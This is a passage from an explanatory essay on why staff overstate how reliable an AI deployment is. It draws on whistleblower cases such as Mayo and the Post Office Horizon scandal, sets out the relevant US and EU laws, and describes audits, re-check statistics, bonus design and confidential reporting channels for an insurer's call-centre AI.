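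The ten other reports make it less likely that Eto misunderstood the study, but how much less depends on where they came from. They would be strong evidence if ten people had each seen the raw results, but would add little to what one colleague knew if all ten had heard about the results from that colleague. It is unclear from the news accounts which is closer to the truth, or whether the ten reports came from ten people.

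The exemption from review is also ambiguous, because US rules exempt some kinds of low-risk research from full review. Review boards mainly protect study participants, so even a full review might not have included a recount of MAYA's errors.

Eto's lawyer, Artur Davis, told MPR News that Eto's willingness to risk her career "tells you something about her level of confidence that she's right." Taking that risk is some evidence that she believes the allegations, but she could still be wrong about what the study team did.

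### Horizon, where judges decided

The case of the British Post Office's Horizon system shows what can emerge when a court examines an insider's account. Horizon is conventional accounting software, built by a company that became part of Fujitsu. The Post Office introduced it in 1999 to record the takings of local branches, most of which belonged to self-employed subpostmasters. When Horizon showed a shortfall at a branch, the Post Office usually held the subpostmaster responsible. It prosecuted about 700 people based on Horizon's figures.

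Richard Roll worked on Horizon for Fujitsu from 2001 to 2004, in the team that investigated faults. In 2015, he told the BBC programme *Panorama* that Fujitsu's engineers could get into branch systems remotely and change data without the subpostmaster knowing. The Post Office had denied that this was possible. In 2019, he told the High Court that software faults had produced false shortfalls in branch accounts, and that when engineers couldn't find the cause, the assumption was that the subpostmaster was to blame. This resembles the insurer's "customer error" category, but subpostmasters could be imprisoned as a result.

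A Fujitsu manager at first rejected important parts of Roll's account of remote access. After Roll explained the engineers' method in more detail, the manager accepted that they could insert transactions that appeared to come from the branch. Roll's memories were about 15 years old and covered only the earlier version of Horizon, so the court also relied on experts who had studied Fujitsu's internal fault records.

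In December 2019, the judge, Peter Fraser, found that the earlier version of Horizon was "not remotely robust" and that bugs in the system could and did cause false shortfalls. In April 2021, the Court of Appeal overturned 39 convictions. It found that the Post Office had known of serious questions about Horizon's reliability and had failed to disclose them to the people it was prosecuting. That finding goes well beyond anything yet established about Mayo. Some employees who defended Horizon may still have honestly believed what their colleagues told them.

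Like Roll, the barrister Simon Clarke raised the alarm. In 2013, he advised the Post Office that a Fujitsu engineer who had given expert evidence for its prosecutions had failed to disclose bugs he knew about. The Post Office most needed to hear this warning but also had the most to lose from making it public, and convicted subpostmasters didn't see the advice until their appeals, years later.

Fifteen years passed between Roll's departure from Fujitsu and the judgment. British law has protected workers who disclose a miscarriage of justice since the late 1990s, but an engineer who fixes a fault in a branch's accounts may not know that the subpostmaster is on trial because of that fault. The analyst at the insurer who finds a wrong answer about burst pipes may also never learn that it led the caller to spend $15,000 on repairs.

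Roll's account was also unusually easy to test, because whether engineers could insert transactions was a yes-or-no question and Fujitsu had records of its faults. The subpostmasters' lawsuit gave outsiders access to those records. Eto's lawyers could ask for MAYA's test results in the same way if the court denies the request to dismiss the case.

### What US law protects

Most American employees work "at will", so their employer can dismiss them for any reason that the law doesn't forbid. No general federal law forbids a private company from firing someone for saying that its AI gives wrong answers. Several laws protect people who report particular kinds of wrongdoing, but whether they cover such a warning depends on who pays for the system and what the firm has said about it.

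| Federal law | What the employee must be reporting | When it might cover the insurer's analyst |
|---|---|---|
| False Claims Act | Fraud against the federal government | The AI's errors lead the insurer to claim federal money it isn't owed |
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act | Fraud, or breaches of securities rules, at a company listed on a stock exchange | The insurer tells investors that its AI solves 70% of calls when managers know it solves 44% |
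| Dodd-Frank Act | Breaches of securities law, reported to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | The same false claim, once the analyst has told the SEC |
| Occupational Safety and Health Act | Dangers to workers | The AI sends repair staff into buildings with live wiring |
| Laws for aviation, cars and consumer products | Safety problems in those industries | Almost never |

An honest mistake about burst pipes fits none of these. But private insurers sell and manage flood policies for a federal programme that pays the claims. If the AI labels burst pipes as floods and the insurer knowingly bills that programme, the False Claims Act may apply. Two claims adjusters sued State Farm under that law, alleging that it blamed flooding for wind damage after Hurricane Katrina so that the government would pay. A jury found in their favour on the claim it examined, and in 2016 the Supreme Court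 let the verdict stand.

Eto relies on the same Act. According to the complaint, as reported by DHInsights, Mayo receives about $498 million a year in federal and state research funding and must attest for each federal grant that it follows the rules on privacy and research with people. Eto therefore has to connect the warnings about MAYA to possible fraud on the government, not just show that MAYA made many mistakes. But Eto doesn't have to prove that fraud took place, because the Act also protects employees who reasonably believed they were trying to stop it.

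Judges can read this protection narrowly. Becker's Hospital Review's *Judge dismisses former director's retaliation suit against MercyOne* describes the Iowa case of Cynthia Tener, a former hospital director who claimed that MercyOne fired her for raising concerns. The hospital had received complaints that Tener created a toxic work environment. The judge ruled that she hadn't given enough facts to show that retaliation was the sole reason for the firing, and suggested that state law might offer a remedy. Iowa and Minnesota are in the same federal appeals circuit, so Eto may have to meet the same test. Employers can offer other reasons for a firing, such as a performance plan, a poor "cultural fit" or a restructuring.

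Eto also claims that Mayo discriminated against her because of a disability and interfered with her medical leave. These claims don't depend on AI, so she could win them even if every allegation about MAYA were wrong. She could also lose the entire case even if the 67% figure were accurate.

Some employees are in a stronger legal position when they report a physical danger, because an injury is easier to connect to a safety law than a wrong answer about insurance is. Robert Gruendel, the former head of product safety at the robot maker Figure AI, sued the company in November 2025, alleging that it fired him after he warned that its humanoid robots were strong enough to fracture a human skull. Figure said it dismissed him for poor performance.

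State laws fill some of the gaps. California protects employees who reasonably believe they are reporting a breach of any law, even if they tell only their manager. Many states also forbid insurers from knowingly misrepresenting a policy to someone making a claim, so an error nobody has noticed may not break these laws. If the analyst reports the error and the sponsor chooses to leave the AI running, a second report is more likely to be protected than the first.

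Employees who first challenge retaliation internally can miss the deadline for a legal complaint. They have 180 days after the retaliation to complain under Sarbanes-Oxley and only 30 under the Occupational Safety and Health Act, and an appeal to human resources doesn't normally pause either period. The False Claims Act allows three years.

Even whistleblowers who win their cases wait years for compensation. Veronica Nannis, a lawyer who handles such cases, told DHInsights that they take two to three years "if they're fast". Someone on Eto's reported salary who found no other work would go without $332,000 to $498,000 in that time. The False Claims Act provides for double back pay, but only for those who win.

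### Newer laws for AI

Laws written specifically for AI mostly concern much larger dangers than a misstated policy. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, protects employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents at companies that train the most powerful AI models. It covers reports of breaches of SB 53 itself and warnings of catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. SB 53 does not protect the insurer's analyst, because the insurer only uses an AI that another company trained.

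The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, is broader. As introduced, it would cover employees and contractors who report a breach of federal law involving AI, a security weakness that could let someone steal the technology, or a failure to respond to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. An AI that told callers to switch the electricity back on in flooded houses might meet that standard, but one that confused floods with burst pipes probably wouldn't, even if it did so often.

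The European Union's 2019 whistleblowing directive is broader. It covers breaches of EU law in listed areas, including financial services, product safety, data protection and consumer protection. Employees must have had reasonable grounds to believe their report was true, but they can keep their protection if it turns out to be wrong. A firm that punishes someone who has made a report must prove that it acted for another reason, which would considerably help a person in Eto's position.

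The EU's AI Act extends the whistleblower directive to breaches of the Act, and set August 2026 as the starting date. But the Act doesn't require every chatbot to be accurate. Its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" uses, such as deciding who gets a job or setting the price of health insurance. For a call centre AI, the main requirement is that callers are told they are talking to a machine. The insurer's analyst would do better to rely on consumer protection law, since wrong answers about what a policy covers can mislead customers.

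### Why lawsuits don't show how common misreporting is

A dispute becomes a lawsuit only if someone notices a problem and complains, the firm punishes them or appears to, and they find a lawyer and decide that a public fight is worth it. As an invented example, suppose that 1,000 firms use AI and that the implementing team hides serious errors in 100 of them.

| | Team hides errors | Team is honest |
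|---|---|---|
| Firms | 100 | 900 |
| An employee suspects concealment and complains | 20 | 45 |
| The firm punishes the employee | 10 | 15 |
| The employee sues | 3 | 3 |

The public would see six lawsuits, and in three of them the employee would be wrong to think the team had hidden errors. Of the 100 teams that did hide errors, 97 would never appear in court. All six employees might still deserve to win, because punishing someone for a reasonable but mistaken suspicion can be unlawful.

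The number of lawsuits also depends on how the law rewards whistleblowers. Dyck, Morse and Zingales found that employees revealed 41% of the frauds in healthcare but only 14% in other industries. In healthcare, the False Claims Act can give whistleblowers a share of the money the government recovers. Healthcare workers may differ in other ways, but the gap suggests that many employees elsewhere know about frauds they don't report.

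Lawyers expect more cases like Eto's. Nannis predicts many in healthcare, and K&L Gates' *AI in Healthcare* (2025) warns that healthcare employers face a greater risk of whistleblower claims as they adopt AI tools. Nannis and K&L Gates both earn money from such disputes, but the prediction is plausible because more hospitals are using AI. Lawsuits could increase because of wider AI use, better legal protection or more publicity, even if teams misreport no more often than before.

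A firm may never have faced a lawsuit because its team is honest and its AI is reliable, because it settled a complaint privately, or because its employees can't afford to lose their jobs. Some firms fix the problem when an employee first raises it, and these cases rarely become public. In other cases, as with the US tax agency's chatbot, nobody has collected the evidence that an employee could disclose.

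## How firms can get honest reports of AI errors

A firm that wants to hear about its AI's errors has to make sure that someone collects the evidence and that no one suffers for passing it on. Several measures can help, most of them by changing the terms of the earlier calculation, in which staff benefit from overstating the AI's reliability when the loss from an honest report (*G*) is greater than the chance of discovery (*q*) times the loss on discovery (*L*). These measures also catch honest mistakes, which can lead the board to cut the same 60 jobs.

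### An outside definition of reliability

Before launch, a firm can have someone who doesn't report to the project's sponsor write down what counts as a wrong answer, which calls the success rate covers and how high an error rate the firm will accept. That person then tests the AI on calls that the implementing team hasn't seen. The team can still run its own tests, but it can no longer look at eight success rates and choose which one to report.

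This raises *q*, because an overstatement will conflict with a figure that the team doesn't control. It also lowers *G* a little, because a team leader who reports a 12% error rate after an auditor has found the same rate isn't the first to report the bad news.

Hospitals show why the definition matters. In 2012, the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) found that hospitals' reporting systems had missed 86% of the events in which care harmed a patient, according to a later HHS OIG memo. HHS OIG's 2025 update, *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, put the figure at 49%. For the update, investigators identified the harm themselves among 770 Medicare patients who left hospital in October 2018, then asked the hospitals whether their own systems contained the same events.

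According to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*, 154 hospitals answered questions about 266 events. The hospitals had definitely captured only about 35% of them, and investigators couldn't tell whether another 16% had been captured. Staff hadn't considered 46% of the missed events to be harm, and for another 18% recording such events wasn't standard practice. Staff didn't need to conceal anything for these events to go unrecorded. In the same way, a call centre employee who thinks of an AI's muddled answer about flood cover as "unclear" rather than "wrong" would leave it out of a report.

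A good definition doesn't ensure that anyone acts on the result. Hospitals investigated few of the patient harm events they captured. They reported only five of the 15 that federal or state rules required them to report to outside authorities, according to HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States*. Keil and colleagues report that outside consultants gave a clear warning about the US government's health insurance website in March 2013 and that some senior White House officials heard about it in April, but the site still launched in October and ran into many of the problems the consultants had foreseen. The outsider should therefore write down, before the test, what the firm will do if the AI fails it. The sponsor shouldn't choose or brief the outsider, which is what the executives in charge of Phoenix did with their reviewers.

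### Random re-checks by people

An AI that passes testing before launch can get worse afterwards, so people outside the team need to keep comparing its answers with the policy documents. They should check randomly chosen calls, including those the dashboard counts as successes.

A clean result proves less than it seems to. If the true error rate is $p$, the chance of finding no errors in $n$ random checks is $(1-p)^n$. With an error rate of 1% and 300 checks, that is

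$$0.99^{300} \approx 0.049.$$

An AI that gets 1% of calls wrong would pass 300 checks without an error about one time in 20. By the usual 95% standard, a perfect score on 300 calls is therefore compatible with any error rate up to about 1%. If 70,000 calls a month never reach a human, a 1% error rate would mean 700 wrong answers a month. After $n$ checks without an error, the upper limit on the error rate is about $3/n$, so ruling out a rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000 such checks.

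Estimating a rate precisely takes more work. To get within a margin $d$ of the true rate 95% of the time, the insurer needs about

$$n = \frac{1.96^2\,p(1-p)}{d^2}$$

checks. For a 5% error rate and a margin of one percentage point, this gives 1,825. Halving the margin takes four times as many, or about 7,300. The number of calls the AI answers hardly matters, so 1,825 checks would do almost as well for a million calls a month as for 100,000.

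Catching a large overstatement is much easier. Suppose the team reports an error rate of 5% when it knows the rate is 12%. A random sample of 400 calls would contain 30 or more errors over 99% of the time if the rate is 12%, but only about 2% of the time if it is 5%. For a lie of that size, regular checks raise *q* from 0.2 to nearly 1, as long as the author can still be held accountable. If the true rate were 6%, the same 30-error threshold would catch the overstatement only about one time in eight.

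The hospital investigation was a re-check by outsiders, and it found far more harm than the hospitals had recorded. But a re-check can show that a report was wrong without showing that anyone meant to mislead. The insurer's team may have tested the AI on easier calls without realising it, so the insurer should find out what the team knew before punishing anyone.

Re-checks fail if the checkers are wrong. If two experienced claims handlers disagree about 5% of calls, a one-point margin of error is falsely precise, and the insurer first needs to clarify what counts as an error. Having both handlers check the same 100 calls is a quick way to see how often they disagree. Random samples also miss rare errors, such as telling one caller in 5,000 to switch the electricity back on in a flooded house. To find those, the insurer needs an automated grader or people who report the errors they come across.

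### Keeping some work with people

If the insurer sends a random 2% of calls straight to employees, it has a baseline from the same month, with the same storms and the same policy wording. Any difference too large to be chance is probably due to the AI.

Firms should compare error rates by whether a call started with the AI or with an employee, even if it was later transferred, because the AI may pass its hardest calls to employees. Suppose 12% of the calls that start with the AI end in a wrong answer, compared with 8% of those that start with an employee. Checking about 880 calls from each group would give an 80% chance of detecting that difference. The checkers should use transcripts that don't show whether the AI or an employee answered.

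Cutting jobs in stages preserves this baseline and keeps the people who can recognise errors. It also lowers *G*, because a sponsor who stops after 20 redundancies has a smaller mistake to admit than one who has already made 60. The random comparison raises *q*, because a team can't easily present a quiet month as an improvement.

The evidence for staging job cuts is mostly indirect. Commonwealth Bank could reverse its 45 job cuts cleanly because the employees were still there, and they were also the ones who knew that calls were rising. At the Chinese medical-device company, researchers could see the AI quota's effect because branches changed it at different times. Neither case compares staged job cuts with immediate ones.

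Stages also have drawbacks. Experienced employees may use the extra months to find other jobs, leaving the insurer with a weaker baseline and fewer people who can spot errors. Employees who know their calls form the comparison may try harder than usual, making the AI look worse than it would against an ordinary month's work. If the board has already promised investors the full $3 million, the reviews between stages may become a formality.

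### Later bonuses and protection for prompt reports

A firm can make overstating riskier by holding back the bonus until later checks confirm the report. If the leader receives the $40,000 bonus immediately, honesty pays only when the chance of discovery is above 27%. If the leader forfeits the bonus on discovery, the threshold drops to 21% ($40{,}000/190{,}000$), because deferral in effect raises *L* by adding the bonus to the original $150,000 loss.

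Changing what the bonus is for has a larger effect. Suppose the insurer pays $30,000 for a report that later checks confirm, whatever the report says about the AI, and $10,000 more if the AI works. Staff who honestly report failure then lose only $10,000, and honesty is their better choice if the chance of a false report being discovered is above about 5%. A little evidence suggests that such rewards matter. Keil and colleagues compared 162 working professionals in the United States with 192 in Singapore, and the Americans responded more strongly to promises of rewards for accurate reporting.

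A deferred bonus can also give the team a new reason to stay quiet about errors. If the leader would lose the bonus over errors caused by the vendor's update in month ten, the leader will want nobody to find them before month twelve. The insurer should therefore cancel the bonus only if the report was wrong about something the team could have known. It should also keep holding the bonus if the leader changes jobs.

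Protecting people who promptly report errors lowers *G* directly. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which serves US aviation, is the longest-running example. In December 1974, an airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington hit a mountaintop after a misunderstanding about when its crew could descend. ASRS's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts that another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines. ASRS opened in April 1976 to provide one.

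The FAA, which regulates US aviation, pays for the system and rewards people who use it. According to NASA ASRS's *ASRS Program Briefing*, the FAA can still find that a reporter broke a rule, but it imposes no fine and doesn't suspend their licence if:

- they sent the report within ten days of the violation, or of when they learned or should have learned of it
- they didn't break the rule deliberately
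- the FAA hasn't found them in violation during the previous five years
- the case doesn't involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence

The ten-day limit would be useful at the insurer because, without a deadline, a team could hide errors for months and claim protection the day before an audit. One of the state auditors whom Keil and colleagues interviewed thought project staff held back bad news because they expected to fix the problem and report it next month. Under the limit, a team member who found the flood errors on Monday could report them without penalty by the following week, but one who had known about them since June could not.

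Denmark went further in August 2001 by making reporting compulsory, making it illegal for the authorities to disclose reports, and ruling out prosecution based on them. Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003) says that reports of problems during flight operations rose by more than 75%. About 24% of the 3,617 reports in 2002 concerned air traffic control, and many of these described a type of event that nobody had reported before. Because Denmark made all three changes at once, the rise doesn't show how much of it the protections caused. Dekker and Laursen write that reports increased hugely in every system that moved to confidential reporting, so compulsion is less likely to explain all of Denmark's increase.

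### Why heavier penalties can deepen concealment

In the Netherlands, by contrast, a prosecution appears to have discouraged reporting. In 1998, a Delta Air Lines crew at Amsterdam abandoned a take-off in poor visibility when they saw another aircraft being towed across the runway. Prosecutors took three air traffic controllers to court, which found them partly at fault but didn't punish them. The aviation journalist Julian Moxon writes that controllers then reported half as many incidents, and that the head of the Dutch air traffic service said, "We are still suffering because of it." An editorial in Flight International adds that reporting had not fallen like this across Europe as a whole, which makes it more likely that the prosecution was the cause. Still, this is one country, and the figure comes from an organisation that wanted legal protection for its staff.

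The prosecution punished the original mistake, so it raised *G*. A heavier penalty for hiding mistakes raises *L* instead, but it can also lower *q*. If the insurer doubles the penalty for overstating from $150,000 to $300,000, colleagues may hesitate to report someone whose career it would end, and the team may take more care to leave no evidence. If *q* falls from 0.3 to 0.12 as a result, the expected loss from overstating falls from $45,000 to $36,000. That is less than the $40,000 cost of honesty, so the heavier penalty has made overstating worthwhile.

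A heavier penalty also gives anyone who has already overstated the AI's reliability more reason to defend that report at the next review. The insurer can avoid this by keeping a serious penalty for errors that people hide and imposing none for errors they report in time. A larger difference between the two gives people more reason to come forward.

An amnesty that is too generous would give teams less reason to prevent errors, because they would never suffer for them. The ASRS rules deal with this by excluding deliberate and repeated violations. Firms also have to keep the promise of amnesty every time, because one sponsor who takes someone off a project for reporting an error could undo years of reassurance.

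### Confidential channels

The FAA chose NASA to run the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) because it neither investigates accidents nor punishes pilots. NASA's analysts remove identifying details from each report, return the part of the form with the reporter's name as proof of filing, and destroy the original. The rules bar the FAA from asking who sent a report and NASA from telling the FAA. NASA ASRS's *The Case for Confidential Incident Reporting Systems* describes similar programmes that individual airlines have adopted for their own pilots, so the idea can work inside a single company.

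At the insurer, a confidential channel would let the analyst who finds the wrong answers report them to internal audit without the sponsor learning who reported them. This lowers the analyst's risk in speaking up, which the law does little to reduce. It also raises *q* for the author of the board paper, since any colleague could use the channel to contradict the paper.

Keeping employees' names confidential may work as well as complete anonymity. In *Whistleblowing in public accounting*, 122 auditors said how likely they would be to report wrongdoing inside their firm. They were less willing if the firm would disclose their identity, but no more willing to report anonymously than through a channel that kept their name confidential. They were also more willing if they trusted the firm to investigate and act. If employees insist on anonymity, the insurer should be able to reply to them. In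 *The impact of anonymous, two-way, computer-mediated communication on perceived whistleblower credibility*, investigators regarded anonymous reporters as less credible than named ones when messages went only one way, but there was no significant difference when the two sides could exchange messages.

Trust in the boss may matter more than the design of the reporting channel. In *Toward a Theory of Whistleblowing Intentions* (2010), Keil and three colleagues studied how 159 experienced IT project managers would respond to a project in trouble. Each manager judged several versions of a story, so the researchers could work out how much weight each detail carried. The details included personal responsibility for reporting, trust in the supervisor, anonymity, management's responsiveness, and whether the organisation's climate encouraged reporting. In what appears to be a later account of this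 study, Keil and colleagues rank trust in the supervisor first.

The managers seemed to weigh the overall benefits of reporting against its overall drawbacks, and most of the details influenced them by changing that balance. This resembles the comparison of *G* with *qL*, except that it can include benefits other than money. It also suggests that an insurer that opens a hotline but leaves a distrusted sponsor in charge has addressed one of the weaker influences. Sponsors can earn some trust by being open themselves, since Keil and colleagues found that employees report more truthfully when they think their superiors are candid with them.

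The ranking describes what managers said they would do about an imaginary project. Oelrich points out in *Intention without action* (2021) that many whistleblowing studies survey students or staff from only a few companies, so it is often unclear whether a measure works in real organisations. Boise State University's *The Whistleblowing Paradox* (2026) summarises research on real companies by Stubben and Welch, who found that firms with active internal reporting systems faced fewer government fines and lawsuits. Well-run firms may be more likely both to have such systems and to avoid fines, so the systems may not explain the whole difference.

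Confidentiality is hard to maintain in a small team. If only three people have seen the flood calls, the sponsor can guess who reported them. Employees also learn not to report problems if the sponsor never replies or nothing happens afterwards.

### When more reported errors are good news

A successful channel will produce more reports of errors, and the board may conclude that the AI is getting worse. Harvard researcher Amy Edmondson ran into this problem in the 1990s when she compared eight hospital units. She expected units with better leadership and working relationships to make fewer drug errors, but the units whose members rated their nurse manager more highly had higher rates of detected errors, according to Psych Safety's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*. CIO Insight's *Forgive and Remember* reports that the best units appeared to make more than ten times as many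 errors as the worst.

Edmondson sent a second researcher to observe the units and interview the staff, without revealing what she had found. In the two units that reported the most errors, nurses described mistakes as natural and said they were never afraid to tell the manager. Elsewhere, a nurse who had made a mistake described being "made to feel like a two-year-old", as Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill* reports. Edmondson concluded that the number of errors detected depends on how willing people are to report them as well as how many they make.

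The number of reported errors is the number of actual errors multiplied by the share that people report. Suppose the insurer's AI gives 6,000 wrong answers a month and employees report 5% of them, or 300. The insurer then opens a confidential channel and fixes the flood answers. Errors fall by a third to 4,000, but employees now report 15% of them, so reports double to 600.

Eight units are too few to settle how often this happens, and later research is mixed. In *Nurses' safety attitudes and their impact on patient outcomes in acute‐care hospitals*, a 2021 review, four of six studies linked better safety attitudes to fewer medication errors. Some of those studies relied on errors that nurses reported themselves, so their results are ambiguous in the same way. *Psychological safety and patient safety*, a 2025 review, found a significant link between staff feeling safe to speak up and patient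 safety in only five of nine studies. According to that review, low reporting could mean either good work or fear.

The same caution applies to aviation. ASRS received about 400 reports a month at first and now generally receives more than 10,000, but flying hasn't become 25 times more dangerous. Reports also fell by 39% in 2020, when the pandemic grounded many aircraft. *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)* warns against drawing statistical conclusions from the number of reports. At the insurer, the random re-checks show how many errors there are to report. If they show 4,000 wrong answers and employees reported 600, the board knows that the channel catches 15% of errors. The board should worry if reports fall but the number of errors found in the re-checks doesn't.

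### Anonymous forecasts

Employees may know that a project is in trouble without having a specific error to report, and a prediction market lets them bet on the outcome. The insurer could create a contract that pays $1 if auditors find an error rate below 8% in March, and let employees trade it under pseudonyms. If the price settles at 35 cents, the traders put the chance of that result at about 35%. A sponsor who has told the board that success is nearly certain would then have to explain the difference.

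Such markets have done fairly well inside firms. Chen and Plott (2002), in *Information Aggregation Mechanisms*, describe small markets at Hewlett-Packard in which employees bet on future sales. The markets were more accurate than the official forecast in six of the eight cases where the company had one. Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2004), in *Prediction Markets*, describe an experiment at Siemens that is closer to the insurer's problem. Employees' bets correctly predicted that a software project would miss its deadline, although the company's planning tools had suggested it could finish on time.

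The best evidence comes from *Corporate Prediction Markets* (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2015), which studied markets at Google, Ford and an unnamed company. The markets' average squared error was up to 25% lower than that of the firms' experts, which makes the typical error up to about 13% smaller. Google's markets were too optimistic, though their biases generally shrank as traders gained experience. Anonymous bets can reveal what people are unwilling to say, but they can't correct optimism that most traders share.

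Most of these markets forecast sales or demand, and nobody's job depended on the price. At the insurer, an employee on the redundancy list might accept losing a $50 stake to push the price down and save a $50,000 job. The forecast can also change the outcome. If a low price leads the board to cancel the deployment, nobody will learn whether the traders were right, so the insurer would have to cancel the bets and return the stakes. When only a few dozen people know the AI well, an anonymous poll may work nearly as well as a market. The insurer could ask each person for the error rate they expect auditors to find and give a small prize for the closest answer.

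### What the insurer could do

The insurer could adopt all of these measures for much less than the $3 million a year it hopes to save. The costs below assume that a check takes ten minutes and costs $5, and that an employee also needs ten minutes to answer a call.

| Measure | What the insurer does | First-year cost |
|---|---|---|
| Outside definition | An auditor and two claims handlers spend a month defining errors and check 1,825 calls | $22,000 |
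| Random re-checks | Checkers review 400 calls a month, and 1,000 more before each round of job cuts | $39,000 |
| Work kept with people | 2% of calls go straight to employees, and checkers review 1,000 of them before each round | $93,000 |
| Staged cuts | The insurer cuts 20 jobs at a time, two months apart | $500,000 in delayed savings |
| Bonuses and amnesty | The leader gets $30,000 for an accurate report even if the AI fails | Up to $30,000 |
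| Channel and forecasts | An outside firm receives reports and runs an anonymous poll | $25,000 |

Without the staged cuts, this comes to about $209,000, or 7% of the annual saving. Staging is much more expensive, because spreading sound cuts over four months loses $500,000. But if the cuts are a mistake that would cost $2 million, stopping after the first 20 jobs would avoid about two-thirds of that cost. Staging is therefore worthwhile only if the chance of a mistake is above about 27%. After a convincing test in all conditions, the insurer could reasonably make the cuts at once.

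The board should agree on a rule for halting job cuts before anyone sees the results. Suppose employees give wrong answers on 8% of calls, and the board decides that the AI must do at least as well on the calls it appears to have resolved. Before each round of cuts, checkers review a random sample of 1,000 of those calls, and the firm cuts the next 20 jobs only if the checkers find 65 or fewer errors. An AI with a true error rate of 8% would pass about 4% of the time, while one with a rate of 5% would pass about 98% of the time. Between rounds, finding 42 or more errors in the monthly sample of 400 calls would also halt the cuts until checkers had reviewed a larger sample.

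This rule is deliberately strict. An AI with a 7% error rate, which is lower than the employees' rate, would pass only about 29% of the time. The board could check more calls to reduce the risk of rejecting such an AI, or accept some delay because it is easier to cut jobs later than to rehire people who have left.

The insurer's AI gets 12% of its apparently successful calls wrong, so the first check would find about 120 errors and all 200 employees would stay. The team could repeat the check only after fixing something, such as the AI's confusion between floods and burst pipes, because an AI whose error rate stays at 8% has about a one-in-three chance of passing at least once in ten attempts. Only the board should be able to override the rule, and it should record its reasons.

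Even a good result in a calm month gives little evidence of how the AI will perform during storms. The last 20 employees should stay until the AI has passed a check that includes a storm week, even if that takes longer than planned. Each month of waiting would cost the insurer about $83,000.
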